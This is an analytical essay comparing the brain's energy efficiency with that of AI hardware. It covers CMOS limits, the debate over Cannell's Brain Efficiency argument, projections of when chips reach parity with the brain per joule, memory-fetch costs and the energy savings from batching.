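Ho and colleagues instead drew many random values from the ranges and got a lower central estimate, 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 FLOP/J. It is lower because an unlucky value in either part is enough to make the total large, while a lucky value in one part can't make up for an unlucky one in the other. (The range they print for wires alone, 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18, seems to come from multiplying by the voltage once instead of twice. The central estimate is too high to contain the same slip.)

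To convert the result to FP16, they assumed that an operation's energy grows with the square of the number of bits. FP16 numbers are four times as long as FP4 numbers, so the limit falls by a factor of 16, to 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J. That is 207 times the H100's efficiency and about 15 times the 2030 reference value. A machine at the limit could perform 5.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s at FP16 on 20 watts, or 9.4 × 10^16 at FP4.

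The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction. In their summary for Epoch AI, Ho and colleagues put the remaining room for improvement at 50 to 1,000 times. Converting to FP16 adds uncertainty. On the H100, halving the precision from 16 to 8 bits doubles the operations per joule, whereas the square rule predicts a fourfold gain. If energy grew only in proportion to the number of bits, the FP16 limit would be 1.2 × 10^15 operations per joule.

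The estimate may be too high for a complete chip because it includes only short wires, like those inside an arithmetic unit. Reading one bit from external memory takes about 5 picojoules today, seven times what an H100 uses for a whole FP16 operation. A chip can read memory less often by reusing each number it fetches, but it still has to fetch some.

Ho and colleagues' estimate of the CMOS limit leaves out reversible computing, analogue circuits, optical connections, carbon nanotubes, and designs that compute inside the memory, all of which could exceed it. The brain is partly analogue and stores its synaptic weights where it uses them, so the limit doesn't apply to the brain or to chips that copy those features.

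### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

The best-known argument that the brain is near a practical limit is *Brain Efficiency* (2022) by Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and brains on the web forum LessWrong. Cannell wanted to know how far hardware could improve after matching the brain. Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, which would leave a great deal of room. If the brain is already close to the practical limit, chips that match it will have little room left to improve.

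Cannell starts from the fact that thermal noise can flip a switch. The probability of an error is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the energy barrier between the switch's two states. At the Landauer limit, the error rate is one half, so the switch is useless. With a barrier of 1.6 × 10^-20 joules, an error still occurs once every 50 to 100 times. Cannell therefore uses a range from 1.6 × 10^-20 to 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, with errors extremely rare at the top of the range.

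He then applies the same switching energy to wires. He treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and each tile uses that energy to pass a bit to the next. This comes to about 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which matches measurements of real wires on chips. For the brain, he assumes the average axon or dendrite carries 10 bits per second. His figures imply about a billion metres of wiring and a minimum of roughly 1 watt for reliable signalling.

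Cannell assumes that each synaptic event is equivalent to an 8-bit analogue multiplication. An analogue signal consists of many charged particles, and random variation in their number limits its precision. Each additional bit of precision requires four times as many particles, so eight bits require 4^8, or about 65,000. At 1.6 × 10^-20 joules per particle, each event takes at least 10^-15 joules. At 10^14 to 10^15 events per second, synapses would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

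The total is between 1 and 2 watts, and Cannell assumes the brain uses 10 watts, so he concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size. By similar reasoning, he estimates that 2021 GPUs are within a factor of 10 to 100 of their limit, which is somewhat closer than the factor of 200 that Ho and colleagues give for the H100.

### Does a synapse need that much energy?

DaemonicSigil objects that a reliable bit doesn't have to use much energy. A high energy barrier protects the bit while the computer stores it, but the laws of physics allow the computer to recover most of the barrier's energy when it erases the bit. Only kT ln 2 has to become heat, however reliable the switch is. The same applies to multiplication. Erasing 16 bits takes about 5 × 10^-20 joules, a twenty-thousandth of Cannell's minimum. Physics also doesn't require a synapse to use analogue signals.

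In the comments on DaemonicSigil's essay, Cannell replied that ordinary chips and brains don't recover the energy, and that he had meant to describe only conventional, irreversible computers. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation" in future. He thereby conceded the point about thermodynamics, but his claim about engineering is still interesting.

Ho and colleagues' model gives that narrower claim some support. Their square rule puts the CMOS limit at 1.2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per joule, or about 8.5 × 10^-16 joules per operation, which is close to Cannell's 10^-15 joules. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ho and colleagues' estimate is uncertain by a factor of five and both analyses draw on some of the same earlier work on the minimum energy of a switch.

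The assumption of eight bits matters more. Bartol and colleagues' measurements of synapse size suggest about 4.7 bits. At five bits, a signal needs only about 1,000 particles, which cuts the minimum energy by a factor of 64. Cannell replies that synapses vary, that the most precise ones account for most of the energy, and that artificial networks need five to eight bits per weight to learn. Those are reasons to think some synapses need eight bits, but his estimate for the whole brain uses eight bits for all of them.

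Measured energy budgets can't show how close the cortex is to the physical minimum. Lennie's figures imply 5 × 10^13 synaptic events per second in the cortex. If each event needs at least 10^-15 joules, the minimum is 0.05 watts, and Levy and Calvert's figure of 0.1 watts for cortical computation is within a factor of two of it. If five bits are enough, 0.1 watts is more than 100 times the minimum.

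A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) thought it implausible that the brain's way of sending signals is close to the most efficient possible. They pointed out that a single spike uses some 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules to cross a synapse and sets thousands of ions flowing, and that the cells then have to pump all of them back. Cannell answered that a synapse also stores a weight, multiplies by it, amplifies the result and adjusts the weight as the brain learns. He estimated that a digital circuit for all this would need tens of thousands of transistors or more. The commenter replied that this still didn't explain why the work requires so many molecules.

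### Do wires have to waste energy?

The physicist Steven Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, rejects the tile model, in which a signal moves along a wire by being copied from each part to the next. Sending a bit from one place to another doesn't erase anything, so it has no thermodynamic minimum energy that grows with distance. If the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage along the whole wire rises with it, so no part has to overwrite a different value stored in the next.

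Byrnes attributes the energy losses in today's chips to a voltage mismatch. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal on a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. Chips use the higher voltage for both. Since energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, the wires use roughly a million times more energy than they need to.

His explanation also accounts for the apparent success of Cannell's tile model. The standard formula for the energy needed to charge a wire, with 500 millivolts and a typical capacitance, gives about 11 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which is within Cannell's range. Agreement with real chips therefore doesn't favour the tile model over the standard formula.

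A contributor called spxtr provided a counterexample, which *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces. A 100-metre coaxial cable that receives 1 watt of signal at 5 gigahertz delivers 94 milliwatts at the far end and loses the rest as heat. According to the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, it can carry 160 billion bits per second:

0.906 watts ÷ (1.6 × 10^11 bits per second × 10^5 millimetres) = 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre

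This is less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. The cable is far too thick to fit on a chip, but it shows that the figure isn't a limit set by physics.

Cannell responded that he regretted the word "fundamental". In his reply to Byrnes, he describes the bound as a trade-off in which wires can waste less energy if they are larger or slower. His evidence is that evolution and engineering produced wiring with similar energy use. He estimates that the thinnest axons use about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre and that those with an insulating sheath use about 5, similar to the copper wires on chips. Byrnes regards the match as a coincidence. He also thinks low-voltage wiring is possible in principle, using tiny voltage converters or new kinds of switch, but he doesn't expect it in commercial chips soon.

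Wiring losses matter much more for the brain than for the CMOS limit. Wires use about half the energy in the middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges, so eliminating their losses would only double the operations per joule. Levy and Calvert estimate that long-distance communication in the cortex takes 35 times as much energy as computation. A brain-like machine that used almost no energy to send signals could therefore be far more efficient than the brain, even if its synapses were no better.

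Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who organised the prize for checking Cannell's claims, gave $150 each to DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the CMOS study. Gietelink Oldenziel had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's view to give a talk on it, but wrote afterwards that he had become "much more skeptical" and that the tile model was probably invalid. He judged the contest as a layman and awarded the prizes for advancing the debate rather than for being right.

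A commenter on the award announcement raised an objection that would hold even if Cannell were right about every synapse and wire. Synaptic operations can't be used for arbitrary arithmetic, as a chip's FLOPs can, and are useful only for the thinking they produce together. Each operation could use as little energy as physics allows while the brain performed a thousand times more of them than its tasks require.

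## Would a chip of 2030 match the brain per joule?

On the brain's 20 watts, a chip at the 2030 reference value of 2 × 10^13 operations per joule would perform 4 × 10^14 operations per second. It would match the brain per joule if the brain's work takes no more than that. The chip's rate is four times an estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s, but only 40% of the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith considers more likely than not to be enough.

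The table below does the same calculation for six estimates of the brain's computation, C. The power is what a chip at the reference value would need to supply C. The parity year is the year in which chips reach C/20 operations per joule if their efficiency grows by 40% a year throughout:

parity year = 2030 + ln[(C/20) ÷ (2 × 10^13)] ÷ ln 1.4

If C is 10^15, for example, a chip must perform 5 × 10^13 operations per joule to match the brain. That is 2.5 times the reference value, a gain that takes 2.7 years at 40% a year.

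| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Basis | Operations per joule at 20 watts | Power needed at the reference value | Parity year at 40% a year | Within the central CMOS limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Low end of Carlsmith's range | 5 × 10^11 | 0.5 W | 2019 | Yes |
| 10^14 | About one FLOP per synaptic event | 5 × 10^12 | 5 W | 2026 | Yes |
| 10^15 | Middle of Carlsmith's range | 5 × 10^13 | 50 W | 2033 | Yes |
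| 10^17 | High end of Carlsmith's range | 5 × 10^15 | 5 kW | 2046 | No |
| 10^18 | Every synapse updated every millisecond | 5 × 10^16 | 50 kW | 2053 | No |
| 10^21 | A deep network for every neuron | 5 × 10^19 | 50 MW | 2074 | No |

Each tenfold increase in C delays parity by 6.8 years. Parity dates for C between 10^13 and 10^17 therefore span 27 years, from before the H100 to well after today's kind of transistor probably stops improving.

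Carlsmith gave a 30% probability to the range from 10^13 to 10^15 and 15% to anything below it. Spreading the 30% evenly on a logarithmic scale and adding the 15% gives a 39% chance that 4 × 10^14 is enough for a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse. The chance should be somewhat higher for a machine that can do the brain's tasks by any method. Doubling the chip's efficiency would add less than five percentage points, so a better forecast of chips would do little to settle the question.

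### How firm are the dates?

At FP16, chips have not reached parity with the brain estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s, although the trend implied they would in 2026. The better Blackwell version delivers 2.3 × 10^12 operations per joule, less than half of what parity requires, and Rubin delivers 1.7 × 10^12. Chips do reach parity at lower precision. Rubin delivers 7.6 × 10^12 operations per joule at FP8, and Blackwell already delivered 9 × 10^12 at FP4.

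Dates projected from real chips are more useful than dates from a trend that FP16 has already fallen behind. The table below starts from the best 2026 figures for Nvidia's chips and shows when they would match the brain per joule, assuming the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s. It uses the same growth rates as before: TSMC's promised energy savings alone, the pace from the H100 to Rubin after adjusting for precision, and Epoch AI's trend.

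| Precision | 19% a year | 28% a year | 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 2044 | 2039 | 2035 |
| FP8 | 2037 | 2034 | 2032 |
| FP4 | 2033 | 2031 | 2030 |

The most plausible of these nine dates is probably 2034, for FP8 at 28% a year. It is close to the 2033 in the main table because FP8 chips should be near the reference value in 2030. The two projections differ more after that, since each further tenfold gain takes 9.3 years at 28% a year, compared with 6.8 years in the main table's projection.

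Longer records support the 40% trend better. Liang (2025), in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*, reports that Nvidia's data-centre GPUs became about 100 times as energy-efficient at FP16 between 2012 and 2025, or 43% a year. If the 2025 figure is for FP4 instead, the gain is about 1,000-fold, or 70% a year. But this period includes the switch to tensor cores, which Nvidia can't repeat, and most of the move to lower precision.

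Olin-Ammentorp extended the trend in AI accelerators and concluded that a digital multiplication could use as little energy as a synaptic operation by about 2035. That agrees with the dates here, since his range for the brain corresponds to 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 operations per second.

The last three dates in the main table are unrealistic as forecasts. FP16 chips would reach the central estimate of the CMOS limit, 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, in about 2040 if they improved by 40% a year from Blackwell's level in 2026. Ho and colleagues interpret this estimate as a 50% chance that efficiency stops improving at or before that level.

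The limit is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is a 4% chance that CMOS chips could reach the 5 × 10^15 FP16 operations per joule needed for 10^17 FLOP/s, and a 14% chance that they will never reach even the 5 × 10^13 needed for 10^15 FLOP/s.

Lower precision would make 10^17 look more attainable. At FP4, the central limit is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, 6% short of parity. Ho and colleagues chose four bits partly because it agrees with existing estimates of the brain's own precision. However, some of the models that lead to 10^17, such as Hodgkin-Huxley, add up many tiny changes in voltage, and 4-bit numbers would probably round most of them away.

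### Why do published figures differ by a factor of 14,000?

Other writers' estimates of the brain's operations per joule range from 3.5 × 10^12 to 5 × 10^16. These writers mostly agree about the brain's power, so their estimates differ almost entirely because they use different values of C.

Olin-Ammentorp's figures are the lowest, because he counts only one operation per synaptic event and assumes 0.7 spikes per second.

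Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, asks how much machine thinking a civilisation could support with the energy it commands. He uses the brain as a yardstick and estimates its computation at 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, or 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 operations per joule. His low estimate counts only the spikes that cross synapses. Adding the processing in dendrites, and then slower chemical signals and glia, raises it.

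Liang divides 10^18 operations per second by 25 watts and gets 4 × 10^16 operations per joule. He takes the 25 watts from Herculano-Houzel's figure of 516 kilocalories a day.

The best-known figure comes from *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In it, the researcher Advait Madhavan writes that the brain performs the equivalent of an exaflop (10^18 operations per second) on 20 watts, which is 5 × 10^16 operations per joule.

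*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* gives an even higher, outlying estimate of 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, based on a proposed architecture in which neurons work together in spherical groups. According to its abstract, the brain is eight orders of magnitude more efficient than the latest chips, but that figure compares how close each comes to the Landauer limit. In operations per joule, the paper's estimate for the brain is 220,000 times the H100's figure, or a little over five orders of magnitude higher.

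| Source | Brain's operations per second | Watts | Operations per joule | Parity year at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olin-Ammentorp | 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 | 20 | 3.5 × 10^12 to 3.5 × 10^13 | 2025 to 2032 |
| Sharma | 10^15 to 10^17 | 20 | 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 | 2033 to 2046 |
| Liang | 10^18 | 25 | 4 × 10^16 | 2053 |
| NIST | 10^18 | 20 | 5 × 10^16 | 2053 |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 6.24 × 10^18 | 20 | 3.1 × 10^17 | 2059 |

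The figures from Sharma, Liang and NIST all trace back to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, so they are not independent. Liang cites both the roadmap and the NIST post for his 10^18. When a reader of the post asked what "equivalent" meant and how anyone had measured it, Madhavan pointed to the roadmap's Appendix A, a list of earlier estimates. He said they were all "in the 10^15 to 10^18 ballpark" and called the calculations back-of-the-envelope.

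Only about half of the estimates in that appendix are in Madhavan's range, and 10^18 is the top of it. Two entries reach 10^18, and neither is good evidence:

- Malickas's range goes up to 10^18 because he allowed for 10,000 synapses per neuron and as many as 1,000 spikes per second, far more than Lennie's energy budget for the cortex can support.
- An entry without a named source divides each neuron into 10,000 compartments and runs the Hodgkin-Huxley equations in each, at 1,200 FLOPs per compartment. Izhikevich's figure of 1,200 FLOPs is for one simulated millisecond, so the entry seems to leave out a factor of 1,000. Correcting it gives 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

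The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap also lists 10^18 in its main table, but that figure is the computing power needed to emulate a brain with a spiking network, which is a different goal from matching the brain's abilities.

Sharma cites the roadmap together with Levy and Calvert, who mainly studied how much energy the cortex spends on computation and on communication. His central value is 10^16 FLOP/s, which he says counts synaptic events and adjusts for the 95% of neural energy that goes to communication. It isn't clear how this adjustment would work, since the share of energy spent on communication doesn't change the number of synaptic events.

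The simplest way to get NIST's figure of 10^18 operations per second is to multiply 10^15 synapses by 1,000 operations per second at each. Olin-Ammentorp's lower figure uses 10^14 synapses and 0.7 operations per second at each. The number of synapses accounts for a factor of 10 in the gap between the two figures, and the rate at each synapse accounts for the remaining factor of 1,430.

The larger factor comes from updating every synapse every millisecond instead of only when a spike arrives. The lower count is the fairer comparison with a chip's dense rating, unless something important happens at synapses between spikes.

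### From a million to seven

Madhavan compares the brain with Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that needs 20 megawatts to perform an exaflop. He concludes that Frontier uses a million times as much power as the brain for the same work. His arithmetic is right, but both sides of the comparison make the gap look larger than it is.

Frontier reached an exaflop on the TOP500 supercomputer benchmark, which uses 64-bit numbers, far more precise than synapses are known to be. It achieved 5 × 10^10 operations per joule on this test. On paper, Rubin achieves 150 times as many with 8-bit numbers (FP8), which reduces the brain's advantage from a factor of a million to 6,600. Using 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain instead of 10^18 reduces it to 6.6. A chip at the 2030 reference value would reduce it further, to 2.5.

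Sharma's comparison depends heavily on which chip figure is used. He assumes that AI hardware sustains 10^12 FLOP/J in 2026 once memory, networks and cooling are included, which makes the brain 50 to 5,000 times as efficient. But he lists a peak of 4 × 10^13 FLOP/J for Blackwell at FP4, slightly below his low figure for the brain. That peak includes operations on zeros that the chip skips, and it is still about twice what Nvidia's ratings imply.

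### Which assumptions matter most?

The table below changes one assumption at a time from a base case. For the brain, the base case uses the logarithmic midpoint of each of Carlsmith's ranges: 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, 0.32 spikes per second and 10 FLOPs per event, which multiply to 10^15 FLOP/s. The chip performs 2 × 10^13 FP8 operations per joule, the most likely figure for 2030, and runs at its peak. It would need 50 watts to match the brain, 2.5 times the power the brain uses.

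| Assumption | Base case | Range | Chip's power divided by biological power | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs per synaptic event | 10 | 1 to 100 | 0.25 to 25 | 100 |
| Number of synapses | 3.2 × 10^14 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 0.8 to 8 | 10 |
| Spikes per second | 0.32 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.8 to 8 | 10 |
| Precision | FP8 | FP4 to FP16 | 1.2 to 8 | 7 |
| Biological power | Brain, 20 W | Whole body, 100 W, to brain | 0.5 to 2.5 | 5 |
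| Throughput | Peak | Peak to 35% of peak | 2.5 to 7 | 3 |
| Data-centre overhead | None | None to 2.1 times the chip's power | 2.5 to 5 | 2 |
| Chip improvement after 2026 | 28% a year | 40% to 19% a year | 1.7 to 3.3 | 2 |

In the base case, no single change to the chip brings it to parity with the brain. Even at FP4, it would use 1.2 times as much power as the brain. The chip does reach parity if any one of the three inputs for the brain is set to its low end, or if the comparison is with the whole body instead of the brain.

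The number of synapses and the firing rate together add less uncertainty than the table suggests, because the brain's energy supply limits their product. Lennie's two estimates of synaptic events in the cortex differ by only a factor of six, whereas multiplying the two ranges in the table gives a factor of 100. The number of FLOPs per event has no such constraint. Researchers can't narrow its range just by counting or measuring, because it depends on which details of a synapse's behaviour matter for the brain's tasks.

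The table also rests on the assumption that only arriving spikes count. If each synapse needed 10 FLOPs every millisecond, the ratio would rise from 2.5 to about 8,000, a larger change than any row in the table makes.

Precision is the most important assumption about the chip, but part of its effect may not be real. The FP4 figure assumes that a 4-bit operation can replace as much of the brain's computation as an 8-bit one. If a program needs twice as many 4-bit operations to get the same result, the advantage over FP8 disappears. The base case uses FP8 because Carlsmith guesses that eight bits are enough to add up a neuron's inputs, even if each synapse stores fewer.

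The factor of three for throughput is typical of large training runs, though it slightly overstates the loss of efficiency because partly idle chips draw less power. Sustained throughput is still the better figure to use, because C is an estimate of the work the brain does, not the most it could do.

Estimates of overhead depend on what they include. Sharma assumes that a data centre draws 1.2 to 1.5 times as much power as its computing equipment, with the extra going to cooling and power conversion. The factor of 2.1 in the table comes from EPRI's estimate for the H100 and also includes the rest of the server and the network, which are part of the computing equipment in Sharma's ratio.

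A comparison that includes a data centre's cooling should arguably include the body too. Olin-Ammentorp uses 100 watts for the whole body when he calculates the energy used in learning, because people learn with their senses and limbs as well as their brains. Comparing the whole data centre with the whole body favours the chip, because it raises the power counted for the chip 2.1-fold and the power counted for the brain fivefold. In the base case, the ratio falls from 2.5 to about 1.

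### A favourable and an unfavourable case

The two cases below show how far apart the results can be within the ranges above. Both use the middle rate of chip improvement, 28% a year. One chooses every other assumption to favour the chip, and the other chooses them to favour the brain.

| Step | Favourable to the chip | Unfavourable to the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 |
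| FLOPs per synaptic event | 1 | 100 |
| Brain's computation (FLOP/s) | 10^13 | 10^17 |
| Chip's peak in 2030 (FLOP/J) | 4.1 × 10^13, at FP4 | 6.0 × 10^12, at FP16 |
| Share of peak achieved | 100% | 35% |
| Total power relative to the chip's | 1 | 2.1 |
| Operations delivered per joule | 4.1 × 10^13 | 1.0 × 10^12 |
| Power needed | 0.24 W | 100 kW |
| Biological power | 100 W | 20 W |
| Result | Chip uses 1/410 as much power | Chip uses 5,000 times as much power |

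In the favourable case, the brain performs 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 operations per second, and the chip supplies them with a quarter of a watt:

10^13 ÷ (4.1 × 10^13) = 0.24 watts

The body uses 100 watts, about 410 times as much as the chip would. Compared with the brain alone, which uses 20 watts, the chip would still be 82 times as efficient.

In the unfavourable case, the brain performs 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 operations per second. The chip's FP16 rating shrinks to a sixth once low utilisation and overhead are included:

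6.0 × 10^12 × 0.35 ÷ 2.1 = 1.0 × 10^12 FLOP/J

Supplying 10^17 operations per second at that efficiency takes 100 kilowatts, or 5,000 times the brain's power.

The favourable and unfavourable cases differ by a factor of two million. The estimates of the brain's computation contribute a factor of 10,000, and everything else contributes a factor of about 200. Neither case is likely, because each needs seven separate assumptions to fall at the same extreme. Both also use inconsistent boundaries, since the favourable case compares a bare chip with a whole body and the unfavourable one compares a whole data centre with a brain.

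A more realistic case keeps 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and an FP8 chip, but assumes that the chip achieves half its peak, as AMD's MI455X did in AMD's own test. It also adds the overhead that SemiAnalysis estimates for the GB200, which raises the power by a factor of 1.56:

2 × 10^13 × 0.5 ÷ 1.56 = 6.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J

The chip and its share of the data centre then need 156 watts, about eight times as much as the brain and 1.6 times as much as the whole body. If C is 10^14 instead, they need 16 watts, slightly less than the brain. They use the same power as the brain when C is 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and by the same reading of Carlsmith's probabilities there is about a 32% chance that this much computation is enough. If chips kept improving by 28% a year with the same utilisation and overhead, they would match the brain per joule at a C of 10^15 in about 2038, four years later than a calculation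 from their peak ratings gives.

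## What does a count of operations per joule leave out?

A count of operations per joule leaves out the energy a chip uses to fetch the numbers it needs, which can be far more than the energy it uses for arithmetic. If a chip had to fetch a weight from its main memory for each of 10^14 synaptic events a second, the fetching would take about 5,500 watts, while the arithmetic would take 5 watts at the 2030 reference value. Chips avoid most of this fetching by using each fetched weight for many users at once. Whether an AI system uses less energy than a person therefore depends largely on how many users share it, how much it writes for each task, and which human energy use the comparison counts.

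### Moving numbers

A GPU keeps most of a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. To use a weight, the GPU has to move its bits across a memory chip, down through the stack and over to the arithmetic units. Moving each bit requires charging millimetres of wire, thousands of times the length of the wires inside a multiplier, and the energy rises with the distance.

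*TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives energy figures for the A100, Nvidia's predecessor to the H100. The table converts them to energy per 16-bit number.

| Step | Picojoules per bit | Picojoules for a 16-bit number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by it and add the result to a total | – | 1.4 |
| Fetch it from the memory inside a core | 1.6 | 25 |
| Fetch it from the cache that all cores share | 4.7 | 75 |
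| Fetch it from HBM | 13.1 | 210 |

On the earlier generation of chip, fetching a number from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes 150 times as much energy as multiplying and adding. For the H100, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.52 picojoules per FLOP and 11.68 picojoules per bit fetched from HBM, which makes the ratio 180 for a 16-bit number. The gap widened because arithmetic improved more than memory did between the two generations.

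Other sources give much lower figures for HBM. *RPU* (2026) cites 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3e, a recent version, and *Processor Memory Integration* (Wittig, 2026) gives about 3.5. These figures cover a shorter path than Karfakis and colleagues' breakdown for the A100, in which the memory and its link to the processor account for 4.6 of the 13.1 picojoules and the rest of the path, on the processor, accounts for 8.5.

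Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, found that the memory in Nvidia's H200 can draw 248 watts, about 35% of the GPU's 700. Chips save energy by reusing each fetched number, but a simulated brain would give them much less chance to do so. Suppose it has 10^14 synaptic events a second, each needing one weight of 4.7 bits, at the H100's energy per bit:

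10^14 × 4.7 × (11.68 × 10^-12) = 5,500 watts

To do this on 20 watts, a chip would have to use only 0.04 picojoules to fetch each bit. Wittig gives about 0.2 picojoules for memory bonded directly on top of the processor. That would reduce the power needed for fetching to 94 watts, provided that the arithmetic units were directly under the weights they needed.

The brain keeps each weight in the synapse that uses it, and IBM's TrueNorth chip has a similar layout. At TrueNorth's 2.5 picojoules per synaptic operation, 10^14 operations a second would take 250 watts. But each chip holds only 256 million synapses, so storing 10^14 would take 390,000 chips. TrueNorth uses SRAM, a fast type of memory that needs six transistors per bit and has barely shrunk in recent manufacturing processes. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*,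 note that the chip companies Cerebras and Groq tried to rely on SRAM alone but later had to add external memory because language models had become too large for it.

### Storing the brain's synapses

Olin-Ammentorp estimates the brain's long-term memory by multiplying its number of synapses by the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues inferred from synapse sizes:

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × 4.7 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 59 to 590 terabytes

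The largest of the 170 accelerators in his survey holds 288 gigabytes of memory. Rubin holds the same amount, according to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), and the H100 holds 80. The low estimate would therefore fill the memory of 205 Rubin GPUs, and the high estimate would fill 2,049. A single Rubin can supply 17 times 10^15 FLOP/s at FP8, so for a model with one weight per synapse, memory would determine how many chips an operator had to buy. The 205 GPUs have a combined power rating of 470 kilowatts, although they would draw much less with their arithmetic units mostly idle.

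The estimate of 59 terabytes could be too low, because it accounts only for the size of each synapse and not for other properties, such as how reliably it releases its chemical signal. It could also be far more than a machine needs, because synapses can differ in size without storing anything useful, and language models do a great deal with much less memory. Katti and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 has over a trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on two Rubins.

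Memory is improving more slowly than arithmetic. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit throughput of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while the speed of their memory rose 17-fold. They suggest stacking flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives, as manufacturers now stack HBM. One stack would hold 512 gigabytes and draw under 80 watts, so 116 of them could store 59 terabytes on less than 9.3 kilowatts. Flash wears out when a computer rewrites it often, so it suits a model whose weights stay fixed but would be a poor substitute for synapses that change as a person learns.

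### Sharing the weights among users

A chip that generates text for a single user fetches each active weight for every token and uses it only once per fetch. With 100 users, it can apply each fetched weight to all 100 conversations before moving on to the next weight. Engineers call this batching, and the number of conversations is the batch size.

Olin-Ammentorp models the effect with a simple formula:

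energy per token = (mb + k) ÷ b = m + k/b

Here b is the batch size, m is the energy each additional user's token takes, and k is the energy each step takes regardless of the number of users. Most of k goes into loading the weights and keeping the chip running.

Measurements by Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, make it possible to estimate both constants. They ran Qwen 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on one B200 GPU. In ordinary conversation, it used 0.209 joules per token at a batch size of 128 and 0.151 at 512. Subtracting one equation from the other gives k:

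k × (1/128 − 1/512) = 0.209 − 0.151, so k = 9.9 joules and m = 0.13 joules

| Batch size | Joules per token | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Formula |
| 4 | 2.6 | Formula |
| 32 | 0.44 | Formula |
| 128 | 0.209 | Measured |
| 512 | 0.151 | Measured |

By this estimate, a token for a lone user takes 66 times as much energy as one in a batch of 512. The estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates far from only two points, and Chung and colleagues describe savings of three to five times from larger batches. The value of k is still plausible, because fetching 32 billion 16-bit weights at the H100's 11.68 picojoules per bit takes 6 joules, and the chip also draws power while it waits for them.

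*Any-Rate* (2026) estimates that computation accounts for at most 0.2% of the energy when a chip loads all of a model's weights for every token. In that case, doubling the chip's operations per joule would save almost no energy.

Lower precision also saves less energy than a chip's ratings imply. When Chung and colleagues compared 16-bit and 8-bit versions of language models, the 8-bit version used more energy in all seven comparisons at batch sizes of 8 to 16, with a median increase of 30%. At batch sizes from 65 to 256, it used less energy in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the median saving was only 11%. Converting numbers between formats takes extra work, and small batches leave the faster arithmetic units idle. The ratings were closer to the measured gain between chip generations. The B200's rated FP16 efficiency implies 38% less energy per operation than the H100's, and the median saving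 in Chung and colleagues' language-model tests was 35%. Individual results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more.

Batching has a limit because users share a model's weights but not their context, which is the text the model has already read and written for each user. The chip stores intermediate results for that text and reads them back for every new token. At a batch size of 128, Qwen 3 32B used 0.312 joules per token on reasoning problems, where answers averaged 7,000 tokens, compared with 0.209 in conversation. The longer texts also took up more memory, so the largest batch that fitted was 128 for reasoning problems, a quarter of the maximum for conversation.

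A brain serves one body and can't divide its 20 watts among 500 separate conversations. A robot that carries its own chip is similarly limited, because it has to react to its own camera images before another 127 robots could send it similar work. It could instead connect to a data centre and share the weights with other robots, but it would then depend on a fast and reliable connection. For a machine that has to work alone, the relevant figure is the one for a batch of one, where the brain's advantage is much larger than operations per joule suggest.

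### Joules per word

People and language models both produce words, so Olin-Ammentorp compares the energy each uses per word. People speak at a median of about 200 words a minute, and the brain uses 20 watts:

(20 watts × 60 seconds) ÷ 200 words = 6 joules per word

The estimate is 12 joules per word at 100 words a minute, the slow end of normal speech, and 4 joules per word at 300, the fast end. Olin-Ammentorp counts all of the brain's power as used for speech, even though the brain is also seeing, hearing and keeping the body alive, because a person can't switch those functions off.

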